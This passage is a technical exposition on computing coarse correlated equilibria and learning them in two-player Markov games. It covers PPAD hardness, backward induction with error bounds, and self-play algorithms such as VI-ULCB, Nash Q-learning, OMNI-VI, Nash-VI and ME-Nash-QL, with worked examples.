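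Going from 10 actions to 1,000 only triples the number of rounds. Accuracy has a much larger effect, since $\iota=0.001$ needs 100 times as many rounds as $\iota=0.01$. Payoffs that range from 0 to $R$ multiply the number of rounds by $R^2$. A linear program is therefore the better choice for a small matrix, because it gives an essentially exact answer. Multiplicative weights suits games with very many actions, and each player needs to know only how well its own actions would have done.

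### Why a Nash equilibrium is harder to compute

In a Nash equilibrium the players act independently, so $\sigma(a,b)=\pi(a)\nu(b)$. The incentive constraints then contain products of unknowns, so the program is no longer linear.

Papadimitriou defined a class of problems called PPAD largely to describe how hard it is to compute a Nash equilibrium. A typical problem in the class concerns a directed graph made of separate paths and cycles. The graph is too large to write down, but a short program computes which node comes before and after any given node. We know one node where a path starts, and have to find another node where a path starts or ends. Such a node must exist, just as every finite game must have a Nash equilibrium. Nobody knows an efficient way to find one, and following the path can take exponentially many steps.

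*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that Papadimitriou's conjecture that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD remained open for more than a decade. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou then proved it for four-player games, and Chen and Deng soon extended the proof to two players. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) shows that no algorithm can find an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. Multiplicative weights can find an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE in time polynomial in both.

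If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed while the game grows, the problem is easier. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that every two-player game with $N$ actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 has an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in which each player uses only about $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ actions. Searching through all the candidates takes time $N^{O((\log N)/\varepsilon^2)}$, which is more than polynomial but less than exponential. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, proved that this exponent is nearly the best possible when $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the game grows. The proof depends on two conjectures:

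- PCP for PPAD, which implies that some equilibrium problems stay hard even if a small fraction of the players may violate their incentive constraints.
- ETH for PPAD, which implies that the path problem above takes nearly exponential time.

*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI preprint that reports a proof of the first conjecture. The second is still an assumption. Other preprints, by OpenAI and Anthropic's model Claude, report refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a related conjecture about 3-SAT, a problem on logical formulas. Deng and colleagues explain that these results don't directly contradict ETH for PPAD, because the reported algorithms save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, which its original statement allows.

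The best polynomial-time algorithm for two players that Deng and colleagues list is by Li and Li, and it guarantees an error of at most about 0.31 on payoffs between 0 and 1. With that error, a player could still be giving up almost a third of the payoff range.

None of this applies to zero-sum games. There the maximizer can look for the policy with the best guarantee, without considering what the minimizer will actually do:

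$$\text{maximize }v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a,b)\ge v\ \text{ for every }b,\qquad\pi(a)\ge0,\qquad\sum_a\pi(a)=1.$$

This is a linear program with $A+1$ variables. A second program of the same kind finds the minimizer's policy, and together the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. With 100 actions per player, each program has 101 variables, whereas the CCE program has 10,000.

If we knew a zero-sum game exactly, we wouldn't need a CCE, but a learning algorithm has only estimates of the payoffs. It may give the maximizer an upper estimate and the minimizer a lower one. These two estimates form a general-sum game, even though the true game is zero-sum, and finding a Nash equilibrium of that game is hard. Bai and colleagues list the running time of an earlier learning algorithm, VI-ULCB, as PPAD-complete. Their own algorithm computes a CCE of the game the two estimates form,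 and it runs in polynomial time.

### Splitting a zero-sum equilibrium into two policies

A player facing an outside opponent can use only its own marginal policy from a CCE. Bai and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, the marginals of an exact CCE form a Nash equilibrium, so the players lose nothing by playing them separately.

Let both players have the payoff matrix $Q$, let $v$ be the value of the game, and let $\sigma$ be a CCE with marginals $\pi$ and $\nu$. The maximizer's inequalities say that following $\sigma$ is at least as good as the best response to $\nu$. A best response to any policy of the minimizer earns at least $v$, so

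$$\sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,Q(a,b)\;\ge\;\max_{a'}\sum_b\nu(b)\,Q(a',b)\;\ge\;v.$$

By the same reasoning for the minimizer,

$$\sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,Q(a,b)\;\le\;\min_{b'}\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a,b')\;\le\;v.$$

The quantity on the left of both lines is the same and must equal $v$, so every inequality is an equality. Hence $\pi$ guarantees a payoff of at least $v$, $\nu$ limits it to at most $v$, and the two are a Nash equilibrium. Since every CCE of a zero-sum game is worth exactly $v$, the choice of objective in the linear program doesn't affect the payoff here.

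For an $\iota$-CCE, the definition puts the payoff of $\sigma$ between two bounds:

$$\max_{a'}\sum_b\nu(b)\,Q(a',b)-\iota\;\le\;\sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,Q(a,b)\;\le\;\min_{b'}\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a,b')+\iota.$$

Comparing the two ends shows that the duality gap of the marginals is at most $2\iota$. Since $v$ lies between the minimum and the maximum, the payoff of $\sigma$ is within $\iota$ of $v$. The payoff of $\pi$ against $\nu$ lies between the same minimum and maximum, so splitting the policy into its marginals changes the expected payoff by at most $\iota$.

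The factor of 2 is sometimes necessary. In rock-paper-scissors, the rule that picks the three ties with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 is a 0.1-CCE, and its marginals have a gap of 0.2 because each player could gain the full 0.1 by deviating.

The argument works only if both players have the same matrix. Xie and colleagues give an example where they don't, shown here with an error of 0.01. The maximizer wants the first number to be large and the minimizer wants the second to be small.

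| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.99, −0.99 | −0.01, −1 |
| Bottom | 1, 0.01 | 0, 0 |

Bottom gives the maximizer 0.01 more than Top whatever the minimizer plays, and against Bottom the minimizer prefers Right. The only exact CCE is therefore (Bottom, Right), which gives the maximizer 0. But (Top, Left) is a 0.01-CCE, since neither player can gain more than 0.01 by deviating, and it gives the maximizer 0.99. So in a general-sum game, unlike a zero-sum one, an approximate CCE with a small tolerance need not have a payoff close to that of an exact CCE.

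### Backward induction

A Markov game generally has too many policies to be solved in practice as a single-round game in which each action is a complete policy. Foster and colleagues point out that the number of policies is exponential. The maximizer alone has $A^{SH}$ deterministic Markov policies, which for 10 states, 10 steps and 2 actions is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Multiplicative weights would need only about 350,000 rounds to reach a tolerance of 0.1 on totals between 0 and 10, since the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, but each round would have to update $10^{30}$ weights. Bai and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm with low regret against every opponent in a Markov game is unlikely to exist, because it would also solve the problem of learning parity with noise, which is believed to be hard.

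Backward induction avoids this by solving one small game for each state and step, starting from the end:

1. Set $V_{H+1}(s)=0$ for every state.
2. At step $h$, beginning with $h=H$, use the Bellman equation to work out each state's payoff matrix $Q_h(s,\cdot,\cdot)$ from the values $V_{h+1}$ already found.
3. Find an $\iota$-CCE $\sigma_h(\cdot,\cdot\mid s)$ of this matrix, with both players using the same matrix.
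4. Set $V_h(s)=\sum_{a,b}\sigma_h(a,b\mid s)\,Q_h(s,a,b)$ and move back one step.
5. When step 1 of the game is done, sum out each player's actions to get the marginal policies $\pi$ and $\nu$.

$V_h$ and $Q_h$ are the true values of the joint policy $\sigma$ because they satisfy its Bellman equations. The 10-state example above requires solving 100 games with two actions per player instead of one game with $10^{30}$ actions. The algorithm of Qiu and colleagues runs the same loop in every episode, but with estimated transitions and two separate payoff matrices.

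### The small game solved

The worked example has two steps, so we start at X. The maximizer earns 1 for a match there and 0 otherwise. Each player's best guarantee is a fair coin toss, and X is worth 1/2. (The all-zero state after a mismatch is worth 0.)

At the start, matching on action 1 pays 1/2 immediately and leads to X, so it is worth $1/2+1/2=1$. Matching on action 2 pays nothing immediately but also leads to X, so it is worth 1/2. A mismatch is worth 0. The matrix for the first step is therefore

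$$Q_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The linear program for this matrix is small enough to solve by hand. Write $\sigma_{ab}$ for the probability of $(a,b)$. Following $\sigma$ is worth $\sigma_{11}+\tfrac12\sigma_{22}$. After simplification, the maximizer's two constraints are

$$\sigma_{21}\le\tfrac12\sigma_{22},\qquad\tfrac12\sigma_{12}\le\sigma_{11},$$

and the minimizer's two constraints are

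$$\tfrac12\sigma_{22}\le\sigma_{12},\qquad\sigma_{11}\le\tfrac12\sigma_{21}.$$

The two that contain $\sigma_{22}$ give $\sigma_{21}\le\sigma_{12}$, and the two that contain $\sigma_{11}$ give $\sigma_{12}\le\sigma_{21}$. All four constraints must then hold with equality. The probabilities of (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2) are in the ratio 1:2:2:4, so they are 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. The value of the game is

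$$V^\star=\tfrac19+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac49=\tfrac13.$$

Summing the probabilities shows that each player chooses action 1 with probability 1/3. The joint probabilities are the products of these marginals, so the players' actions are independent in this game's only CCE. The maximizer plays action 1 this rarely, even though a match there is worth twice as much, because the minimizer mostly avoids it.

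We can check the answer with best responses. If the minimizer plays action 1 with probability 1/3 at the start and tosses a fair coin at X, the maximizer gets $\tfrac13\cdot1$ from action 1 and $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12$ from action 2, both equal to 1/3. The minimizer's policy in the earlier best-response example conceded 9/16, so it fell short of perfect play by $9/16-1/3=11/48$, or about 0.23.

Multiplicative weights would reach nearly the same result in more steps. In round 1, both players choose each action with probability 1/2. The maximizer expects 1/2 from action 1 and 1/4 from action 2. With a step size of 0.04, it raises its probability of action 1 to 0.5025, while the minimizer lowers its probability of action 1 to 0.4975. After about 3,500 rounds, the players' average policies have a duality gap of at most 0.02 in this matrix.

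### How errors add up over the steps

Suppose the solver returns an $\iota$-CCE at every state and step instead of an exact one. In a zero-sum game, the following bounds then hold for every $s$ and $h$:

$$V_h^{\dagger,\nu}(s)-(H-h+1)\iota\;\le\;V_h^\sigma(s)\;\le\;V_h^{\pi,\dagger}(s)+(H-h+1)\iota.$$

The left inequality is the bound on a maximizer who deviates, from the end of the previous section. We prove the right one by working backwards. After the last step every value is zero, so it holds there. Now suppose it holds at step $h+1$. The action values at step $h$ add the same reward to an average of the next values, and averaging cannot increase the error. Therefore $Q_h^{\pi,\dagger}(s,a,b)\ge Q_h^\sigma(s,a,b)-(H-h)\iota$ for every pair of actions, and

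$$\begin{aligned}
V_h^{\pi,\dagger}(s)&=\min_b\sum_a\pi_h(a\mid s)\,Q_h^{\pi,\dagger}(s,a,b)\\
&\ge\min_b\sum_a\pi_h(a\mid s)\,Q_h^\sigma(s,a,b)-(H-h)\iota\\
&\ge V_h^\sigma(s)-\iota-(H-h)\iota.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line uses the minimizer's $\iota$-CCE condition at the current state. Each step adds one more $\iota$, which completes the proof.

At the first step, putting the two inequalities together gives

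$$V_1^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi,\dagger}(s_1)\le2H\iota,\qquad\bigl|V_1^\sigma(s_1)-V^\star\bigr|\le H\iota.$$

The second bound follows because $V^\star$ lies between the two best-response values. With $H=10$ and $\iota=0.01$, the joint policy's value is within 0.1 of the game's value, and the marginals have a gap of at most 0.2. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, 0.2 is 2% of the range of possible total rewards.

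Both bounds can be exact. If the players repeat rock-paper-scissors ten times and use the 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 rule every time, each of them could gain 0.1 per round, so the gap is $2\cdot10\cdot0.1=2$. The joint policy is still worth 0, the value of the game. Now suppose the players play the game at X ten times in a row, and each time a rule makes them match with probability 0.51, with each player equally likely to take either action. This is a 0.01-CCE at every step, and the joint policy is worth 5.1 when the true value is 5. But the marginals are fair coin tosses, which have no gap. The accuracy of the joint policy's value therefore doesn't show whether the marginal policies are good.

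The errors are usually smaller than the bounds allow. In the two-step game, suppose the rule at X makes the players match with probability 0.51, so we value X at 0.51. Solving the first step exactly with this value gives 0.339 instead of 0.333, because the error at X affects only the episodes that reach X, a little more than half of them. The marginals have a gap of about 0.003, compared with a guarantee of $2\cdot2\cdot0.01=0.04$. In a known game, we can calculate the actual gap by running the two best-response recursions on $\pi$ and $\nu$, so the bound is useful mainly for choosing $\iota$ beforehand.

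To guarantee a gap of $\varepsilon$, it is enough to take $\iota=\varepsilon/(2H)$. This is easy for a linear program: a solver that satisfies every incentive constraint to within $10^{-8}$ leaves a gap of at most $10^{-6}$ after 50 steps. It is much harder for multiplicative weights, because the payoffs at the first step can range from 0 to $H$. The number of rounds for one state at that step becomes

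$$\frac{H^2\ln A}{2\iota^2}=\frac{2H^4\ln A}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $H=10$, 10 actions and a target gap of 0.2, this is about 1.15 million rounds, 100 times as many as for a single game with payoffs between 0 and 1.

Discounted games have no last step to start from, but one can cut the game off after $H$ steps, since all later rewards together are worth at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ if each reward lies between 0 and 1. For $\gamma=0.9$, this is below 0.01 after 66 steps. The solver's errors are discounted like rewards, so they add up to at most $\iota/(1-\gamma)$ for each player, or $10\iota$ when $\gamma=0.9$, however long the game lasts.

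The same loop works for general-sum games if we keep a separate value for each player at every state. A player can still gain at most $H\iota$ by deviating, so the result is an approximate CCE of the whole game, but its marginals need not be close to a Nash equilibrium. The policy generally has to change with the time step. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) contrast this with stationary policies in discounted general-sum games, where finding even an approximate CCE is PPAD-complete (*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*).

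## Learning by controlling both players

Backward induction needs the true payoff matrix at every state. A learner that doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities has to estimate these matrices from the episodes it plays and decide which pairs of actions to try. Both tasks are easier if one algorithm chooses the actions of both players.

### Upper and lower estimates

A standard way to explore in a one-player problem is to be optimistic. The learner adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action, with larger bonuses for actions it has rarely tried, and takes the action with the highest total. If that action is worse than it looked, the learner soon finds out by trying it.

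In a zero-sum game, an optimistic estimate of the payoff is high for the maximizer and low for the minimizer. If both players used a high estimate for an untried pair of actions, the maximizer would want to try it, but the minimizer would avoid it and have no reason to test replies that might keep the payoff down. The algorithm therefore gives the maximizer an upper estimate $\overline Q$, which adds a bonus, and the minimizer a lower estimate $\underline Q$, which subtracts it. As long as the two matrices differ, the players face a general-sum game.

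Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that neither player can simply pick its best action in this game, because the best action depends on what the other player does. It is tempting to let each player solve its own matrix as if it were a zero-sum game, but Xie and colleagues warn against this. Here is an example with one state and one step:

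| | Minimizer plays 1 | Minimizer plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer plays 1 | true payoff 0.6, estimates 0.5 and 0.6 | true payoff 0.6, both estimates 0.6 |
| Maximizer plays 2 | true payoff 1, estimates 0 and 1 | true payoff 0, both estimates 0 |

The players have not yet tried (2,1). In the upper matrix, the maximizer's safest choice is action 1, which guarantees 0.6. In the lower matrix, the minimizer's safest choice is also action 1, which concedes at most 0.5. They play (1,1). The maximizer could win 1 against this minimizer by switching to action 2, and the duality gap is 0.4, but the learner seems nearly finished because the two estimates at (1,1) are only 0.1 apart.

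Solving the two matrices together avoids the mistake. In every CCE of this general-sum game, the maximizer plays action 2, and the untried pair (2,1) has probability at least 0.6.

### From Nash equilibrium to CCE

Bai and Jin's algorithm, VI-ULCB (value iteration with upper and lower confidence bounds), estimates the transition probabilities by counting. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step, computing the upper and lower estimates at every state and finding a Nash equilibrium of the general-sum game they form. The players then follow that equilibrium for one episode. After $t$ visits to a pair of actions, the bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{H^2SL/t}$, where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, VI-ULCB reaches a duality gap of $\varepsilon$ after $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed either a simulator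 that can start from any state or a game in which every state is easy to reach.

VI-ULCB's weakness is that it must find a Nash equilibrium at every state, which is PPAD-hard. Bai and Jin note that the Lemke–Howson algorithm usually finds one quickly in practice, and that the difficulty disappears in turn-based games. They also give an algorithm that learns more slowly but always runs in polynomial time. It first treats the two players as a single agent and learns to reach each state in turn, ignoring the rewards. Then it solves the estimated game, which is an ordinary zero-sum game because it has only one estimate of each payoff. This takes about $H^5S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

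Xie and colleagues kept the two estimates and replaced the Nash equilibrium with a CCE, which a linear program can find. To see why this is enough, suppose that $\underline Q\le Q^\star\le\overline Q$ for every pair of actions at some state. Let $\sigma$ be any CCE of the two estimates, with marginals $\pi$ and $\nu$. The algorithm sets

$$\overline V=\sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,\overline Q(a,b),\qquad\underline V=\sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,\underline Q(a,b).$$

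Then

$$\overline V\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_b\nu(b)\,\overline Q(a,b)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_b\nu(b)\,Q^\star(a,b)\;\ge\;V^\star.$$

The first inequality is the maximizer's CCE condition, the second holds because $\overline Q$ is at least $Q^\star$, and the third holds because a best response earns at least the value of the game. The minimizer's condition gives $\underline V\le V^\star$ in the same way. If $V^\star$ lies between the two estimates at the next step, it also lies between them at the current step, provided the bonus is large enough to cover the sampling error. The argument holds for any CCE the solver returns. An $\iota$-CCE weakens each bound by $\iota$ per step.

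Both values are averages over $\sigma$, the policy the players will follow next. The difference $\overline V-\underline V$ is therefore the average uncertainty about the pairs they will try. If it is large, the next episode will probably provide data where the learner needs it.

An algorithm that recomputes the estimates for all steps before each episode gets a stronger result. One can repeat the argument with the value of a best response to $\nu$ in place of $Q^\star$, and similarly for $\pi$, which gives

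$$\underline V_1(s_1)\;\le\;V_1^{\pi,\dagger}(s_1)\;\le\;V^\star\;\le\;V_1^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1)\;\le\;\overline V_1(s_1).$$

The duality gap of the marginals is thus at most $\overline V_1(s_1)-\underline V_1(s_1)$. The algorithm can compute this bound, so it can stop when the bound falls below $\varepsilon$, or return the policies from the episode where the bound was smallest.

### Nash Q-learning, line by line

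Optimistic Nash Q-learning, by Bai and colleagues, also uses a CCE, but it never estimates transition probabilities and never works backwards through the game. It updates its tables after every step of play. At the beginning, every $\overline Q_h(s,a,b)$ is $H$, every $\underline Q_h(s,a,b)$ is 0, and the joint policy is uniform. At step $h$ of an episode, in state $s$, the algorithm does the following:

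1. Draw a pair of actions $(a,b)$ from $\sigma_h(\cdot,\cdot\mid s)$, and observe the reward $r$ and next state $s'$.
2. Add one to the number of visits to $(s,a,b)$ at this step, and call the new total $t$.
3. Replace $\overline Q_h(s,a,b)$ with $(1-\alpha_t)\,\overline Q_h(s,a,b)+\alpha_t\bigl(r+\overline V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\bigr)$.
4. Replace $\underline Q_h(s,a,b)$ with $(1-\alpha_t)\,\underline Q_h(s,a,b)+\alpha_t\bigl(r+\underline V_{h+1}(s')-\beta_t\bigr)$.
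5. Compute a CCE of the matrices $\overline Q_h(s,\cdot,\cdot)$ and $\underline Q_h(s,\cdot,\cdot)$, and store it as the new $\sigma_h(\cdot,\cdot\mid s)$.
6. Set $\overline V_h(s)$ and $\underline V_h(s)$ to the averages of the two matrices under the new $\sigma_h$.

The learning rate is $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$. It equals 1 on the first visit, so the first observation replaces the starting value. After that it falls more slowly than $1/t$, which would give every visit the same weight. With $H=2$, the first four visits have weights of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50 after the fourth update. Recent visits count more because early ones used poor estimates of the next state's value. Each observation's weight, summed over all updates, is $1+1/H$, so an error grows by at most this factor each time it passes back one step. Over the whole episode, it grows by less than a factor of $e\approx2.72$.

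The bonus is $\beta_t=c\sqrt{H^3L/t}$ for a large enough constant $c$. In the two-step game, with $c=1$, 1,000 episodes and a 5% chance of failure, the first bonus would be about 10, although the total reward in an episode is at most 1.5. The bonus would fall below 0.1 only after more than 10,000 visits to the same pair. In practice, the algorithm will probably need a smaller bonus, and the theorem then no longer applies.

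### Two updates in the small game

The two-step game has deterministic rewards and transitions, so a bonus of $0.1/\sqrt t$ is enough to keep the estimates valid. All upper estimates start at 2 and all lower estimates at 0. Suppose that in the first episode the players choose (2,2) at the start, earn 0 and move to X, then choose (1,2) and earn 0 again.

The first update is for (2,2) at the start. The learning rate is 1 and X still has its starting values, so

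$$\overline Q_1(2,2)=0+2+0.1=2.1,\qquad\underline Q_1(2,2)=0+0-0.1=-0.1.$$

The algorithm has learned nothing useful yet, because the result depends on X, which it has not updated. (The published version doesn't cap the estimates at 0 and $H$.)

The second update is for (1,2) at X. There is no later step, so the upper estimate drops from 2 to 0.1 and the lower one goes from 0 to −0.1. The matrices at X are now

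$$\overline Q_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.1\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad\underline Q_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In every CCE of this pair, the maximizer plays action 2 because action 1 has already failed. The values at X remain 2 and 0.

The information about X reaches the start only when the players return. Suppose they get to X through (1,1) in the second episode, and play (2,1) there for a reward of 0. The only CCE at X is then a pair of independent fair coin tosses, with an upper value of 1.05 and a lower value of −0.05. At the start, the only CCE is now (2,2), so the third episode begins with that pair. Its second visit has a learning rate of 3/4 and a bonus of 0.07:

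$$\overline Q_1(2,2)=\tfrac14(2.1)+\tfrac34(0+1.05+0.07)\approx1.37.$$

If the two visits had equal weights, the upper estimate would still be 1.61. The lower estimate becomes −0.12, and the true value, 0.5, lies between the upper and lower estimates. In a longer game, it would take many more visits for information from the last step to affect the estimates at the first step.

### Accurate values, exploitable policies

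Bai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, $V^\star$ always lies between the two estimates and the average difference $\overline V_1(s_1)-\underline V_1(s_1)$ over $K$ episodes is at most of order $\sqrt{H^5SABL/K}$. About $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are therefore enough to learn the value of the game to within $\varepsilon$.

This doesn't mean that the policies are good. The estimate for a pair of actions at the start is a weighted average of the values the algorithm assigned to later states on past visits. Its policies at those states have changed since then, so the estimate doesn't guarantee how the current policies would do against a best response. (VI-ULCB avoids this problem because it recomputes every step for the current policies.) Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, note that the policies Nash Q-learning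 uses to explore can be arbitrarily poor. Someone who stopped the run when the two values met and deployed the last pair of marginals would have no guarantee that those policies were good.

Bai and colleagues solve this by returning a mixture of all the past policies, which they call a certified policy. A mixture can be safe even when none of the policies in it is. At X, an opponent can hold the maximizer to 0 if the maximizer always plays action 1 or always plays action 2. But a maximizer who flips a fair coin before the episode to choose between these two policies is guaranteed an average of 1/2.

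The maximizer executes its certified policy like this:

1. Before the episode, pick one of the $K$ training episodes at random, with equal probability.
2. At the current state, draw an action from the marginal policy the algorithm had at the beginning of that training episode.
3. See what the opponent did, and look up the earlier visits to this state and pair of actions at this step, up to the training episode in use.
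4. Choose one of those visits at random, using the weights from the learning rate, and switch to the training episode in which it happened.
5. Continue from step 2 at the next state.

Suppose the players in a two-step game choose (2,2) at the start, and that pair was recorded in four earlier episodes. The maximizer then plays X as it would have in the first, second, third or fourth of those episodes, with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. The minimizer's certified policy works the same way, and the two players need no shared signal.

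The weights are chosen to match the update rule. After $t$ visits to $(s,a,b)$,

$$\overline Q_h(s,a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^t w_i\Bigl(r+\overline V_{h+1}^{(i)}(s_i')+\beta_i\Bigr),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of visit $i$, $s_i'$ is the state that followed it, and $\overline V_{h+1}^{(i)}$ is the upper estimate at the time. Working backwards, suppose each $\overline V_{h+1}^{(i)}$ is at least what a best response would earn against the minimizer's certified policy from that time. An opponent facing the mixture doesn't know which visit the minimizer has drawn, so it has to use one reply against all of them. It can't earn more than the weighted average of the separate best responses, and $\overline Q_h$ is at least as large as that average. The CCE inequality then gives the same bound for $\overline V_h$.

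The duality gap of the two certified policies is therefore at most the average of $\overline V_1(s_1)-\underline V_1(s_1)$ over training, so $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to learn the policies as well as the value. However, the certified policies depend on the history of play, and executing them requires keeping the policies from all of training, so storage grows in proportion to $K$.

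### Large games with linear features

All of these tables have an entry for each state and pair of actions, which is impossible in a large game. Xie and colleagues replace the tables with linear functions in their algorithm OMNI-VI (optimistic minimax value iteration). They assume that somebody has supplied a list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a,b)$, and that both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in these features:

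$$r_h(s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^\top\theta_h,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^\top\mu_h(s').$$

The learner doesn't know $\theta_h$ or $\mu_h$. Under this assumption, the action values of every pair of policies are also linear in $\phi$, so the learner needs only $d$ coefficients per step. This is a strong condition. It would not be enough for the values alone to be linear, because the backward recursion might then produce functions that are not. (Other methods learn the features from data as well.)

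Before each episode, OMNI-VI works backwards through the steps. At each step it fits the upper coefficients by least squares, using $r+\overline V_{h+1}(s')$ from all past episodes as the target, and it fits the lower coefficients in the same way. Then it adds or subtracts the bonus

$$\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi},\qquad\Lambda_h=I+\sum_{\text{past episodes}}\phi\phi^\top,$$

where $\beta$ is proportional to $dH$ and the sum uses the features seen at step $h$. The bonus is large when $\phi$ points in a direction that the data barely cover. If there is one feature for each state and pair of actions, the bonus is just $\beta/\sqrt{1+N}$ after $N$ visits. Finally, the algorithm finds a CCE of the two estimates, but only at states it has actually met, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states.

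With high probability, the sum of the duality gaps over all $K$ episodes is at most of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, again ignoring logarithms, where $T=KH$ is the number of steps played. Dividing by $K$ gives an average gap of about $\sqrt{d^3H^4/K}$, so about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough for an average gap of $\varepsilon$. With 20 features, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, this is 80 million episodes. With 100 states, 10 actions per player and one feature for each combination of a state and both players' actions, $d$ would be 10,000 and the number of episodes would be $10^{16}$, so the bound is useful only when there are far fewer features than combinations.

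This bound applies when the algorithm controls both players, which Xie and colleagues call the "offline" setting. Their "online" algorithm controls only the maximizer and plays against an arbitrary opponent. It needs only the upper estimate and solves an ordinary zero-sum game at each state.

### Why a CCE can jump

The usual error bounds for least squares assume a target that was fixed in advance, but OMNI-VI computes its target, $\overline V_{h+1}$, from the same past episodes that it uses for the fit. The table-based methods don't have this problem. The standard remedy is to prove the bound for a finite list of targets that comes close to every function the algorithm could produce. Such a list is easy to construct for the possible $\overline Q$. It also covers the possible $\overline V$ if a small change in the payoffs can cause only a small change in the value.

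In a zero-sum game, if no payoff changes by more than $\delta$, the value changes by at most $\delta$. In a general-sum game, a player's payoff under a CCE can change by much more. In the game above with rows Top and Bottom, the only exact CCE was (Bottom, Right), which gave the maximizer 0. If we raise both of the maximizer's payoffs in the Top row by 0.02 and lower both of the minimizer's payoffs in the Left column by 0.02, Top becomes slightly better than Bottom for the maximizer, and the minimizer's best reply to Top is Left. The only CCE is then (Top, Left), and the maximizer's payoff rises from 0 to 1.01.

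Although the payoff jumps, the old policy is still almost an equilibrium of the new game. If no payoff changes by more than $\delta$, a CCE of one game is a $2\delta$-CCE of the other, because the payoffs from following it and from deviating each change by at most $\delta$. Xie and colleagues use this fact in their algorithm, which rounds the coefficients of the two estimates to a fine grid, computes a CCE of the rounded game, and then uses that joint policy with the original estimates.

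There are only finitely many rounded games, so the error bound can cover all of them. The algorithm rounds to a precision of $\delta=1/(KH)$, which adds at most $8/K$ to the bound on the duality gap. Each rounding takes about $d^2$ operations because the algorithm never has to write out the grid. The paper leaves open whether a better proof could avoid rounding.

The example is also a reason not to judge convergence by whether the joint policy has stopped changing, because two solvers, or two runs with slightly different data, can return very different equilibria even when their estimates are nearly the same.

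### Nash-VI

Liu and colleagues returned to using tables and estimated transition probabilities. Their algorithm, Nash-VI (optimistic Nash value iteration), has the same structure as VI-ULCB but computes a CCE instead of a Nash equilibrium and uses a better bonus. VI-ULCB multiplies its estimated transition probabilities by a value estimate from the same data. To be safe, its bonus covers every value function the data might have produced, which adds a factor of $\sqrt S$.

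Nash-VI splits this error into two parts. One is the error in predicting $V^\star$, a fixed function, and an ordinary bonus that shrinks like $\sqrt{1/t}$ covers it. The other part depends on how far the current estimates are from $V^\star$. A second bonus covers that:

$$\gamma_h(s,a,b)=\frac cH\sum_{s'}\widehat P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\bigl(\overline V_{h+1}(s')-\underline V_{h+1}(s')\bigr),$$

where $\widehat P_h$ is the estimated transition probability. This bonus shrinks by itself as the two estimates approach each other. Because of the factor $1/H$, it increases the total error by only a constant factor over the whole episode. The second bonus reduces the number of episodes from $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ to $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$. Basing the first bonus on the observed variance of the next state's value, instead of on its largest possible range, removes another factor of $H$.

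Nash-VI uses on the order of $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while any algorithm needs at least order $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$. It returns the marginals of the joint policy from the episode with the smallest $\overline V_1(s_1)-\underline V_1(s_1)$. This single pair of Markov policies is much easier to store and run than a certified mixture.

### ME-Nash-QL

The more recent *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* aims for the same number of episodes without storing transition probabilities. Its algorithm, ME-Nash-QL, adds two ideas to Nash Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning discards much of its data because the learning rate gives old visits little weight. ME-Nash-QL splits the next state's value into a reference value and the difference between the current estimate and that reference. Once the reference is fixed, all past visits can be used to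 estimate its average. The difference is small, so recent visits are enough to estimate it.

The second idea is to fix the reference early. The algorithm stops updating a state's reference soon after that state's upper and lower values come within 1 of each other.

ME-Nash-QL returns a single pair of Markov policies, which the original Nash Q-learning could not do. It also takes the minimum of each new upper estimate and the previous one, and the maximum for lower estimates, so upper estimates never rise and lower estimates never fall. This step is delicate because the previous estimate belonged to the previous joint policy, and a new CCE can have a higher upper value than the old one. The guarantee therefore depends on showing that the minimum never falls below what a best response to the new policy would earn. If a simulator of the game is available, training a best response against each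 returned policy is a sensible check.

### Which bound is best

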